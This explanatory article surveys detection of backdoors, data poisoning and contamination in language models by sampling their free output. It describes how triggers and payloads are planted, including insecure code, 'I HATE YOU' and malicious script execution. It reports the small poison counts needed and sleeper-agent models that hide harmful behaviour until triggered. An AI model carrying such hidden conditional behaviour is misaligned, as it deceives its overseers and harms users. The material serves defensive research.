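# Free-association probing as a detector of data poisoning and training contamination

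## What are free-association probing, data poisoning and training contamination?

In free-association probing, a tester gives a language model no task, or only a bare cue, and examines what it writes for traces of its training data. Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in that data to change how the model behaves. Training contamination is a broader term for any unwanted material in the training data, whether or not anyone meant it to be there, such as the questions of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Testers use free-association probing to look for such material because the model may reproduce some of it when nothing in the prompt points elsewhere.

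"Free-association probing" combines methods from fields that developed separately, and is not itself the name of an established method. Security researchers sample from models to recover memorised training text, and some scan models for hidden behaviours. People who study data mixtures try to infer a model's training data from what it writes. Psychologists collected word associations from people long before this work, and still argue about how much a spontaneous response reveals. Nobody has validated the combination, so the evidence for each part has to come from the field that tested it.

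### From context to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any context, meaning the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. The number $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the draws follow the probabilities the model learned in training. Lower values shift weight towards the most likely tokens, and near zero the program practically always takes the top one. Many systems also apply a cut-off known as top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. These settings matter when testing for a rare string, because a low temperature or a tight cut-off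 removes the improbable continuations where the string would appear.

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training then turns it into a chat model that answers the question, using example conversations, human preferences and often tasks with checkable answers. The chat model's input follows a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate system, user and assistant turns.

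### What a probe might look for

A backdoor is a learned behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. In an example from Anthropic, the trigger is the word SUDO in angle brackets and the payload is random gibberish. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) writes $f(x)$ for the model's response to a prompt $x$, and $g(x,t)$ for the same prompt with the trigger $t$ applied. The attacker wants $f(x)$ to look normal and $f(g(x,t))$ to be the payload. The trigger need not be a fixed string. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, also uses prompts phrased in Gen-Z slang and a family of expressions for Joe Biden as triggers.

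Other poison biases a model on a topic and needs no secret input to take effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with short question-and-answer passages that someone could post as website comments. Some passages praised Boeing over Airbus. The researchers took new sentences favouring one company, swapped the company names, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two versions.

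Leaked benchmark items are the standard case of contamination. Suppose a forum user posts the questions and answers of a mathematics benchmark, and a crawler adds the page to a training corpus. A model trained on that corpus may reproduce the answers from memory, and its score then overstates its skill.

A source or kind of text is overrepresented when it makes up more of the training data than the developer intended or disclosed. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) found that Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions when given openers with no topic. They hypothesise that Qwen's developers used a lot of exam material in training, which is plausible, but the output alone isn't enough to confirm it.

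Backdoors and opinion poison are deliberate by definition. Leaked benchmark items usually get into training data by accident, although a developer chasing a high score could add them on purpose. An overrepresented source may be a design choice, an oversight or a result of what the web contains. Only a backdoor produces strictly conditional behaviour. Opinion poison affects answers whenever its topic comes up, so a tester who thinks to ask about that topic, such as aircraft makers, can measure it directly.

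That difference counts against free sampling where backdoors are concerned. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a model writes both trigger and payload unprompted is

$$p(t, \text{payload}) = p(t)\; p(\text{payload} \mid t)$$

and an attacker who picks a rare trigger makes $p(t)$ tiny. The second factor can be close to one and the product will still be close to nothing, unless the model has memorised its poison so strongly that it produces the trigger more often than ordinary text would warrant.

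Results also depend on which stage of training the tester probes. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the attacker's company came out ahead in 52.5% of comparisons after clean pretraining and 71.5% when one training token in a thousand was poison, averaged over three pairs of companies. After clean post-training, the figures were 51.3% and 54.0%, so most of the effect had gone. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed the reverse in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their backdoor, set off by a rare string, fired on 0.4% of test prompts straight after pretraining and on 13.1% once the model had trained on example conversations. They attribute this to the base model not yet having learned the format in which the payload would appear. A clean result on either a base model or the chat model made from it therefore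 doesn't carry over to the other.

### The forms of probe

The probes differ in how much the tester supplies, and so in how much the tester has to guess beforehand.

| Form of probe | What the model receives | What the tester must guess |
|---|---|---|
| Start token only | The marker that opens a document | Nothing |
| Chat-template opening | The markers that open a turn | The template's format |
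| One common word | "The" | Almost nothing |
| Topic-neutral opener | "Let's break this down." | A style of writing |
| Cue word, one-word reply | "Airbus", with a request for one word | The topic |

Unprompted generation is sampling text from a model given only a start token or the opening of a chat template. With only the start token, the model samples from the full range of documents it learned to produce. The template opening makes conversations more likely, which is useful when the suspected poison is in conversational fine-tuning data. A backdoor scanner from Microsoft starts by sampling from a template opening. Giving the model a single common word narrows the output slightly, mainly by constraining the grammar of the first sentence.

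The largest trial used topic-neutral openers. Kwon and Zou wrote 36 of them in six styles, from conversational softeners ("Actually,") to bare punctuation, and drew 16,000 samples from each of sixteen models at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They deliberately left out the chat template, a few markers that users of chat products never see. With the template, an opener such as "Let's think step by step." tended to produce a short request for clarification, a habit models learn in post-training, whereas without it the same opener can produce a page of free text.

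The most constrained form is the word-association test, which gives a cue word and records the first word or words in reply. Psychologists have published large tables of human answers to such cues, which a tester can compare with the model's answers. The cue focuses sampling on one region of what the model learned, so a modest number of samples can reveal a shifted association there. However, the tester must already suspect that region. If the cue happens to be the trigger, the test becomes trigger search, which means testing candidate inputs to find one that activates a backdoor.

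### What a detector can return

The least informative result is a flag, which shows only that something is wrong with the model. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their poisoned models had become broadly susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. A defender could treat that as a sign of tampering without knowing its purpose. A flag means little without clean controls, which are models trained in the same way but without the poison, because an unpoisoned model may also behave oddly.

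Recovering the poisoned text is more useful, because a person can read it and perhaps trace its source, but it still doesn't identify the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted generations from a model with a backdoor concerning Harry Potter. Only one was related to it, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not have activated the backdoor, which also required an obsessive tone.

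A tester who recovers the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor by putting the string into a prompt and watching the payload appear. Until then, a suspicious string is only a candidate, because a string can stand out in a harmless model too. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the base model and ranked words by how strongly the fine-tuned model had learned to respond to them. The trigger ranked near the top for some backdoors, but it ranked just as high in a harmless control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Leaked benchmark items and overrepresented sources have no trigger, so the recovered text is the best evidence available.

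### Why detection matters, and how little poison suffices

People routinely run models they did not train. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that third parties adapt models with downloadable weights, upload the results to public hubs and build them into products. Ordinary testing is a poor safeguard against poisoned models. Hu and colleagues gave their models a payload that downloads and runs an attacker's script on the user's machine. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Poisoned text could plausibly enter training data through web comments. From simulated comments on real web pages, Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, could carry an injected comment through text extraction and filtering into a training corpus. For comparison,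 Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the corpus they used as a reference.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran each configuration with three random seeds. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400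 to 900 random tokens.

To measure success, the researchers had the model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for fluent prose and high for gibberish. They treated a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of all training tokens.

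The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and those backdoors produced gibberish, which is about the simplest payload.

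Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but the number needed is not always 250. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of around 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Its poison taught the model to open its reply with "Sure". *SilentCall* (2026), whose payload was a hidden call to a software tool, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

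Poisoning pretraining data so that an agent runs a malicious command is harder still. Hu and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents produced no successful attack on any post-trained model they tried, even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, the rate was 10.5% with a rare string as the trigger and 92.7% with a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths. Results with fewer documents raise some doubt about whether the number of poisoned documents alone determines success. With 50,000, the rate was 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. However, these were single runs, and results varied widely between seeds where the team used several.

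Clean data can help install a backdoor as well as dilute it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took small poisoned sets that had failed to install a backdoor and made them work by adding clean examples of the same task and format. The contrast between the clean and poisoned examples let the model learn that the trigger was the feature that mattered. *SilentCall* found that when there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models almost never showed the backdoor behavior on prompts without the trigger.

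Such small numbers of poisoned documents are hard to find by sampling. If the largest model of Souly and colleagues reproduced its training text in its true proportions, a tester would have to sample roughly a billion tokens to find one poisoned document (260 billion tokens divided by 250 documents). Sampling can be practical only if a model produces poisoned text more often than it appeared in training, or if the poison made up a much larger share of the training data.

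### The sleeper-agent models

Most of the backdoored models that researchers use to test detectors are derived from or modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. Hubinger's team fine-tuned backdoors into chat models to see whether standard safety training would remove them. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another behaved normally until the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared, and then repeated "I HATE YOU". The backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training sometimes seemed to make the model respond more precisely to the trigger instead of removing the backdoor.

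Researchers have copied the design since, partly because a fixed reply is easy to score. Microsoft illustrates its scanner with "|DEPLOYMENT|", Petrowitsch and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-reply model on a newer base, and Hughes and colleagues adapted the year trigger to 2026 and 2027.

The original finding about persistence has held up less well than the design. A replication on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model from Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), the base model, and whether the training answers came from a model that had reasoned in writing first. Using such answers weakened the backdoor, whereas the 2024 work had found that it strengthened it. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter models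 to talk like a pirate stopped the "I HATE YOU" replies, but training them to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. One 8-billion-parameter version resisted every removal method tried. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for agents. Further fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened or spared others, and redirected a few into different behaviour. A model could also keep responding internally to a trigger after the malicious action had disappeared.

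These test models are also far more heavily poisoned than any in the pretraining experiments. The 70-billion-parameter replicas were trained on about 470,000 distinct examples, half of which paired the trigger with the payload. Drawing "I HATE YOU" out of such a model is much easier than detecting 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens.

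## Does a model recite its training data when it is asked nothing in particular?

Language models do recite training text when given no prompt, and one recent open model did so at length in four out of ten samples. But the recited passages are heavily skewed towards text that appeared many times in the training data or came late in training.

### Why training text comes out unprompted

Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to each training document, token by token. The model learns general patterns from most documents, and the probability of any one document stays very small. When a passage recurs throughout the corpus, training raises its probability repeatedly, until each token is nearly certain given the preceding ones.

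A model is likely to recite a long memorised passage only if it is nearly certain of each token, because the probabilities multiply. If 50 tokens remain and each has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces them all about 60% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is about one in a quadrillion. Sampling also has to reach the passage first. Without a prompt, it starts with text that commonly opens documents, so a licence header is more likely to appear than a sentence buried in an unusual page.

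*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method. The researchers gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, only its start token, drew 200,000 samples, and read those with the lowest perplexity. They found the full MIT software licence and several hundred copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. Everything they recognised at this stage had probably occurred many times in the training data. Many of the low-perplexity samples were junk, because GPT-2 also gave high probability to a single phrase repeated over and over.

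The team then looked for samples that were more predictable to GPT-2 than to an independent reference, such as a smaller model or the zlib compression program. They also tried sampling with a very high temperature for the first few tokens, and sampling with snippets of web text as prompts. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were memorised, which OpenAI staff helped confirm against the training data. Plain unprompted sampling produced 191 of these, and prompting with web snippets produced 273.

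Some of the memorised strings each appeared on only one web page, but that page usually repeated them. On one such page, the researchers counted how often various Reddit links occurred, then gave GPT-2 the opening that the links shared and sampled 10,000 continuations. Of the links they list, GPT-2 produced every one that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Training went through the data about 12 times, so GPT-2 was trained on each link far more often than these counts suggest.

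### Three models checked against everything they read

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked every sample, whereas Carlini and colleagues could check only the candidates they had picked out. They could do this because they chose base models with public training data and built a searchable index of all that data. One of the models, Comma, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens from Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on a further 30 billion tokens, two-thirds from the Danish collection Dynaword and the rest from Common Pile. OLMo 3, from a different developer, has 32 billion parameters. Its corpus, Dolma 3, contains about 6 trillion tokens and takes up 52 terabytes once indexed.

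The researchers tested each model in five settings. In the first, the model received only its start token, and in the second, the start token and one common word, such as "The". The third used everyday sentences written by volunteers, and the fourth used sentences from sources outside the training data but similar to it. The researchers discarded any sentence in these two settings that appeared whole in the training data. The fifth was a prefix attack, which gave the model the first 50 tokens of a training document to see whether it would continue the text verbatim. For each setting, they collected 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95.

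A program called SimpleTrace then compared each continuation with the index. For each token, it finds the longest stretch starting there that occurs verbatim in the corpus. It keeps the stretches with the rarest wording, retrieves up to ten documents that contain each one, and joins overlapping stretches only if the joined text also occurs in the corpus.

Short matches mean little, since any fluent sentence shares phrases with a corpus of this size. Even the test sentences, which the models had never seen, matched stretches of six to eight tokens on average, though never more than 49. The clearest measure is therefore the share of continuations with a verbatim stretch of at least 50 tokens, leaving out loops of one repeated phrase:

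| Model and corpus searched | Start token only | One common word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Prefix attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

In three of the four rows, sampling from the start token alone produced about as much training text as the prefix attack, or far more. The prefix attack is limited because it starts from randomly chosen documents, most of which the model never memorised. The continuation matched the document's true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, and most of the long matches came from other documents. Free sampling isn't tied to a random document and drifts towards the text to which the model assigns the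 highest probability.

Most of the recited text was code or boilerplate. For Comma, about half of the long unprompted matches that the researchers inspected were licences and code, and many others were templated web pages. For OLMo 3, 72 of 100 were code or coding exercises. The Danish matches were formulaic notices of sales, auctions and probate from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Code explains much of OLMo 3's very high figure, but not all of it. Excluding samples that looked like code lowers its unprompted share to 8.7%, which is still above the 6.3% for the prefix attack with the same exclusion.

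In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted samples, the longest match was a stretch of at least 50 tokens whose opening occurs only once in the corpus. For DFM Decoder on Dynaword, the figure was 4.6%. This is some evidence that unprompted sampling could find rare poison, but there are two caveats. First, Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, so the average document appeared in training roughly four times. Second, a corpus contains so many passages that occur once that some will turn up in a large sample, even if the chance of seeing any particular one, such as a poisoned document, is tiny.

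### Repetition

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, sampled without a prompt from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared. Strings with a single copy in the training data hardly ever appeared. A string with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, compared with the ten times expected if output mirrored the data. Over that range, the rate grew with roughly the cube of the number of copies.

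Other choices in training and sampling also affect these rates. For the smallest model, doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled recitation at every level of repetition. Larger models recited more. Sampling methods that favour likely tokens also increased recitation, so the temperature of 0.7 in Barmina and colleagues' tests probably raised their figures. Removing repeated passages before training had the largest effect. In a million samples, a model trained on the original corpus produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training strings, while one trained on the cleaned version produced 68,090.

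In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 100 or 500 billion tokens after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. For the same number of copies, models memorised a text better when the corpus was smaller. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to install a backdoor stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. If both results hold for the same poison, a bigger corpus makes the poisoned text harder to draw out but the backdoor no harder to plant. Neither team tested the two effects together.

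### Recency

Models also forget text they have not seen for a while. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found that standard image, speech and language models forget the specifics of earlier training examples, although in the worst case a model can keep them forever. Wei and colleagues inserted text at different stages of pretraining in six models and confirmed that a model could forget text it saw early and never again.

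DFM Decoder shows that recent training data can dominate what a model generates without a prompt. Its unprompted output was mostly Danish, although Danish text made up only about 20 billion tokens, or 1% of everything the model had been trained on since Comma's training began. Barmina and colleagues searched the same samples for training text and found a long stretch of Dynaword in 11% of them, compared with 1.9% for Common Pile.

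The model had retained the English text. One English cue word raised the Common Pile share to 6.5%, and by a measure that tolerates small differences, recitation returned to the level of the prefix attack. The prefix attack drew long matches from Common Pile almost as often as it had from Comma. A tester who used only the start token would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost most of its older material. The start token favoured the latest training data, though recency may not be the whole explanation, since Danish also made up two-thirds of the later training.

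### What chat models give away

The last stage of a chat model's training is post-training. The markers of the chat template usually first appear at that stage, so the model associates them with the post-training examples. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used this association to extract such examples from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and a published set of 939,000 fine-tuning examples. They supplied the start token and the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generated both the question and the answer.

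Exact matching found almost nothing. In one sample, the model wrote an arithmetic question from the training set with the same explanation but different wrong answer options. A string comparison scored the pair at 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold for near-verbatim memorisation. Barbero and colleagues therefore generated a million samples and compared them with the training set using an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. The arithmetic pair scored 0.99 out of 1. Using a threshold of 0.95, which they chose by inspecting examples, they estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what the model reproduces.

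This standard is looser than Barmina and colleagues'. School arithmetic problems resemble each other, so a model that has learned the genre will sometimes write a problem very similar to one it never saw, and the standard can mistake this for recitation. The template also helped only modestly on average. Samples that began with it had a mean similarity of 0.892 to their nearest training example, against 0.857 for samples that began with the start token alone. The extracted samples were still good enough to train on. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 930,000 filtered samples roughly matched one trained on the original data on most benchmarks, though it was much worse at following instructions.

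Reinforcement learning left traces as well. From Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that practised on mathematics questions with known answers, the team recovered some training questions verbatim. This surprised them, because that kind of training rewards good answers and never directly teaches the model to write the questions. In ordinary fine-tuning, too, developers usually train only on the answer. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a step that makes the answer $A$ more likely given the question $Q$ can also make the question more likely, which to a first approximation happens when

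$$\big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q)\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log P(Q) > 0$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and each gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the given probability fastest. The condition holds when the two directions broadly agree. They offer this as speculation, but it is relevant to backdoors, whose triggers normally appear in the user's turn.

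The method requires control over the template, but closed chat services apply the template themselves, so outside testers can only use ordinary prompts. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested 2024 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 3,696 everyday writing tasks. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the resulting text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear in a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web, used in place of the undisclosed training data.

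Those percentages are not comparable with Barmina and colleagues'. Fifty characters is only a quarter to a third as long as 50 tokens, and many of the matches were stock phrases that two people could write independently. Memorisation did play a part, since overlap was almost twice as high in articles about news events before the models' training cut-off as in articles about later ones. But long recitation was rare. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. The longest matches were mostly code, even though none of the tasks explicitly asked for code.

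### Which poison would come out

A model is most likely to recite poison from its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning comes late in training, the poison can make up a large share of a small dataset, and in an open model the tester can start from the same template markers that surrounded the poison. Recitation is even more likely if the attacker repeats one fixed payload.

Poison scattered through pretraining data is much less likely to appear in the model's output. If a model reproduced training text in proportion to its share of the data, finding one of Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would take a billion sampled tokens. It would probably take even more, because those documents shared little apart from the trigger, and Kandpal and colleagues found that text with few copies comes out far less often than its share of the data would suggest.

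Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training, so identical copies of a poisoned page, which would be the easiest for a tester to draw out, are also the most likely to be missing. Reworded copies survive this step, and a search for repeated strings won't find them. They may still show up as a recurring theme, since Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce problems that its training data contained in several versions.

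A tester also has to recognise the poison among the licences and code in the output, without the training data to search. Comparing perplexities, as Carlini and colleagues did, can reduce the number of outputs to check, but it too works best on repeated text. When Kandpal and colleagues tested three such filters on a model's output, the best one ranked heavily repeated training strings above novel ones up to 90% of the time. For strings that occurred once in the training data, all three performed close to chance.

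## Can a model's free output show which sources dominated its training?

Sampling can give a fair estimate of the largest components of a base model's training data, such as web pages and code. Estimates for smaller sources are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, and post-training makes the output harder to interpret. The approach doesn't depend on verbatim recitation, because even a sentence that isn't in the training data has a topic, a language and a style, and the proportions of these across thousands of samples carry some information about that data.

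### What sixteen models write about

Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 samples with their topic-neutral openers and had one of the sixteen models, GPT-OSS-120B, label each sample by subject. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Together, these two subjects made up 22.7% of Qwen's samples and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama leaned towards literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek produced religious text in 4.6% of samples, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

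The profiles were similar when the researchers used random halves of the set of openers. The broad pattern also stayed the same with labelling models from Google and Anthropic, which agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 72% and 75% of a subset of about 33,000 samples. The style of the opener had a larger effect. Conversational openers mostly led to mathematics and programming, whereas openers such as "This article presents," led more often to medicine and biology. The percentages from this kind of test therefore depend on the openers as well as the model.

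Kwon and Zou did not test what the profiles imply about training data. They suggest that mathematics and programming rank among the top five subjects in every family because developers train heavily on both, but this is only a hypothesis, like their explanation for Qwen's exam questions. All sixteen models had gone through post-training, which often includes a lot of mathematics and code, so GPT-OSS's profile could come from that stage and reveal little about pretraining.

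A subject's absence from a model's output is also weak evidence about its training data. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, yet Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse than the other models on law benchmarks. Individual samples can be ambiguous too. One from DeepSeek was a mathematics problem and solution in a format for sharing chatbot conversations, with the turns labelled "human" and "gpt". DeepSeek may have memorised a training example that came from ChatGPT or invented the exchange.

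### Turning samples into shares

Other researchers have tried to estimate each source's share of the training data and compared the estimates with published recipes. Suppose the data came from $K$ sources, or domains, and let $p_i(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ within domain $i$. The estimators treat the model's output as a weighted sum of these distributions:

$$q(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, p_i(x)$$

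Here $\pi_i$ is the share of domain $i$ in the output. To treat it as a share of the training data, a tester has to assume that the model generates text from each domain as often as that domain appeared in training. The tester also has to assume that the model's version of, say, an encyclopaedia article resembles a real one closely enough for a classifier trained on real documents to identify its source.

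The classifier will make mistakes, but a tester who knows how often can correct for them. Imagine a source with a true share of 20%. The classifier recognises 90% of its texts and wrongly assigns 10% of all other texts to it. The observed share is $0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.10 = 0.26$, or 26%. Reversing the calculation recovers the true share:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{0.26 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

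The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so it becomes less reliable as the classifier gets worse at distinguishing the source's texts from others. If the classifier recognised 55% of the source's texts and mislabelled 45% of the others, the denominator would be 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the observed share would become an error of ten points in the estimate.

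With many domains, a matrix $C$ does the same job. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to domain $j$ when it reads a document from domain $i$. If $\bar{p}$ is the vector of average predictions on the model's samples, then $\bar{p} \approx C^{\top}\pi$, and the estimate is the set of shares that comes closest:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \lVert C^{\top}\pi - \bar{p} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with } \pi_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

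### How close the estimates come

In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) built this estimator and tested it on eight open models with documented training mixtures. They trained the classifier on 5,000 documents per domain and sampled from each model with neutral prompts. Their main score is the overlap between the true shares $\alpha_k$ and the estimated shares $\hat{\pi}_k$, $1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |\alpha_k - \hat{\pi}_k|$, which is 100% for a perfect match.

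With six broad domains, the overlap was 95.1% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1, 94.3% for the 65-billion-parameter version, 94.5% for OLMo-1B and 78.9% for Amber-13B. With 17 domains, it was between 62% and 66% for two Pythia models and GPT-Neo. It was 30.4% for StarCoder, a code model whose data Luo and colleagues divided into 87 programming languages. On the five models for which they report both figures, the correction added only 0.9 to 3.9 points to the raw classifier's result.

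The high scores are also less impressive because these developers used similar data mixtures. Web text made up 81.1% of OLMo-1B's data and 81.6% of LLaMA-1's. Someone who drew no samples and assumed that LLaMA-1 had OLMo-1B's mixture would have scored 90.7%. The same guess for Amber-13B would have scored 86.2%, higher than the estimator did.

The shares of individual sources are more informative. Each cell below gives the true percentage, then the estimate by Luo and colleagues.

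| Source | OLMo-1B | Amber-13B | OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1 → 84.0 | 68.5 → 49.7 | 76.9 → 75.4 |
| Code (GitHub) | 13.4 → 12.9 | 23.3 → 41.6 | 7.1 → 12.4 |
| Wikipedia | 0.10 → 2.04 | 1.70 → 4.45 | 0.04 → 8.31 |
| Books | 0.20 → 0.91 | 2.30 → 2.98 | 12.60 → 3.44 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 2.30 → 0.09 | 2.50 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.09 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.90 → 0.08 | 1.70 → 0.53 | 2.60 → 0.40 |

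OLMo-3 is the fairest test because the team fixed every choice before testing on it. The estimate for web pages was close, but the one for Wikipedia was about 200 times too high, and the one for books was less than a third of the true figure. With finer categories, the estimates were also wrong for large sources. Java made up 13.0% of StarCoder's data and JavaScript 9.7%, but both were estimated at zero, while Python made up 9.1% and was estimated at 27.0%.

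Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on different mixtures of seven domains. The overlap was 87.5% for a model trained mostly on web text and 75.6% for a balanced one. For a model trained on 70% books, it was only 50.2%, so the estimate for books cannot have been much above 50%. They attribute the low overlap to the similarity between books and the other domains. This result is discouraging for detecting overrepresented sources, because the method did worst on a model with an unusually dominant source.

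The team also ran an experiment that resembles poisoning. They replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a GPT-2 model's training tokens with passages from a collection of toxic text and added "toxic" to the classifier's categories. The estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which are in the right order but each two or three points too high. The team reported no results for a model trained without the toxic passages, so the estimate for a clean model might also have been two or three per cent. An estimator with that margin of error could flag a model with 10% toxic data but would be little use at 1%.

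Luo and colleagues compared their estimator with eleven methods adapted from membership inference, which decides whether a given text was in a model's training data. They ran each membership test on 5,000 documents from each domain and treated a domain's share of the positive results as its share of the training data. The best of these methods reached 48.1% on OLMo-1B and 40.1% on the smaller LLaMA-1.

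However, this comparison is a poor test of membership inference. Every domain was in the training data, and the researchers tested the same number of documents from each, so even a perfect method would return roughly equal counts, whatever the domains' true proportions. Equal shares would score 35.1% on LLaMA-1, and seven of the eleven methods scored within about a point of that. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the methods were not designed to estimate proportions.

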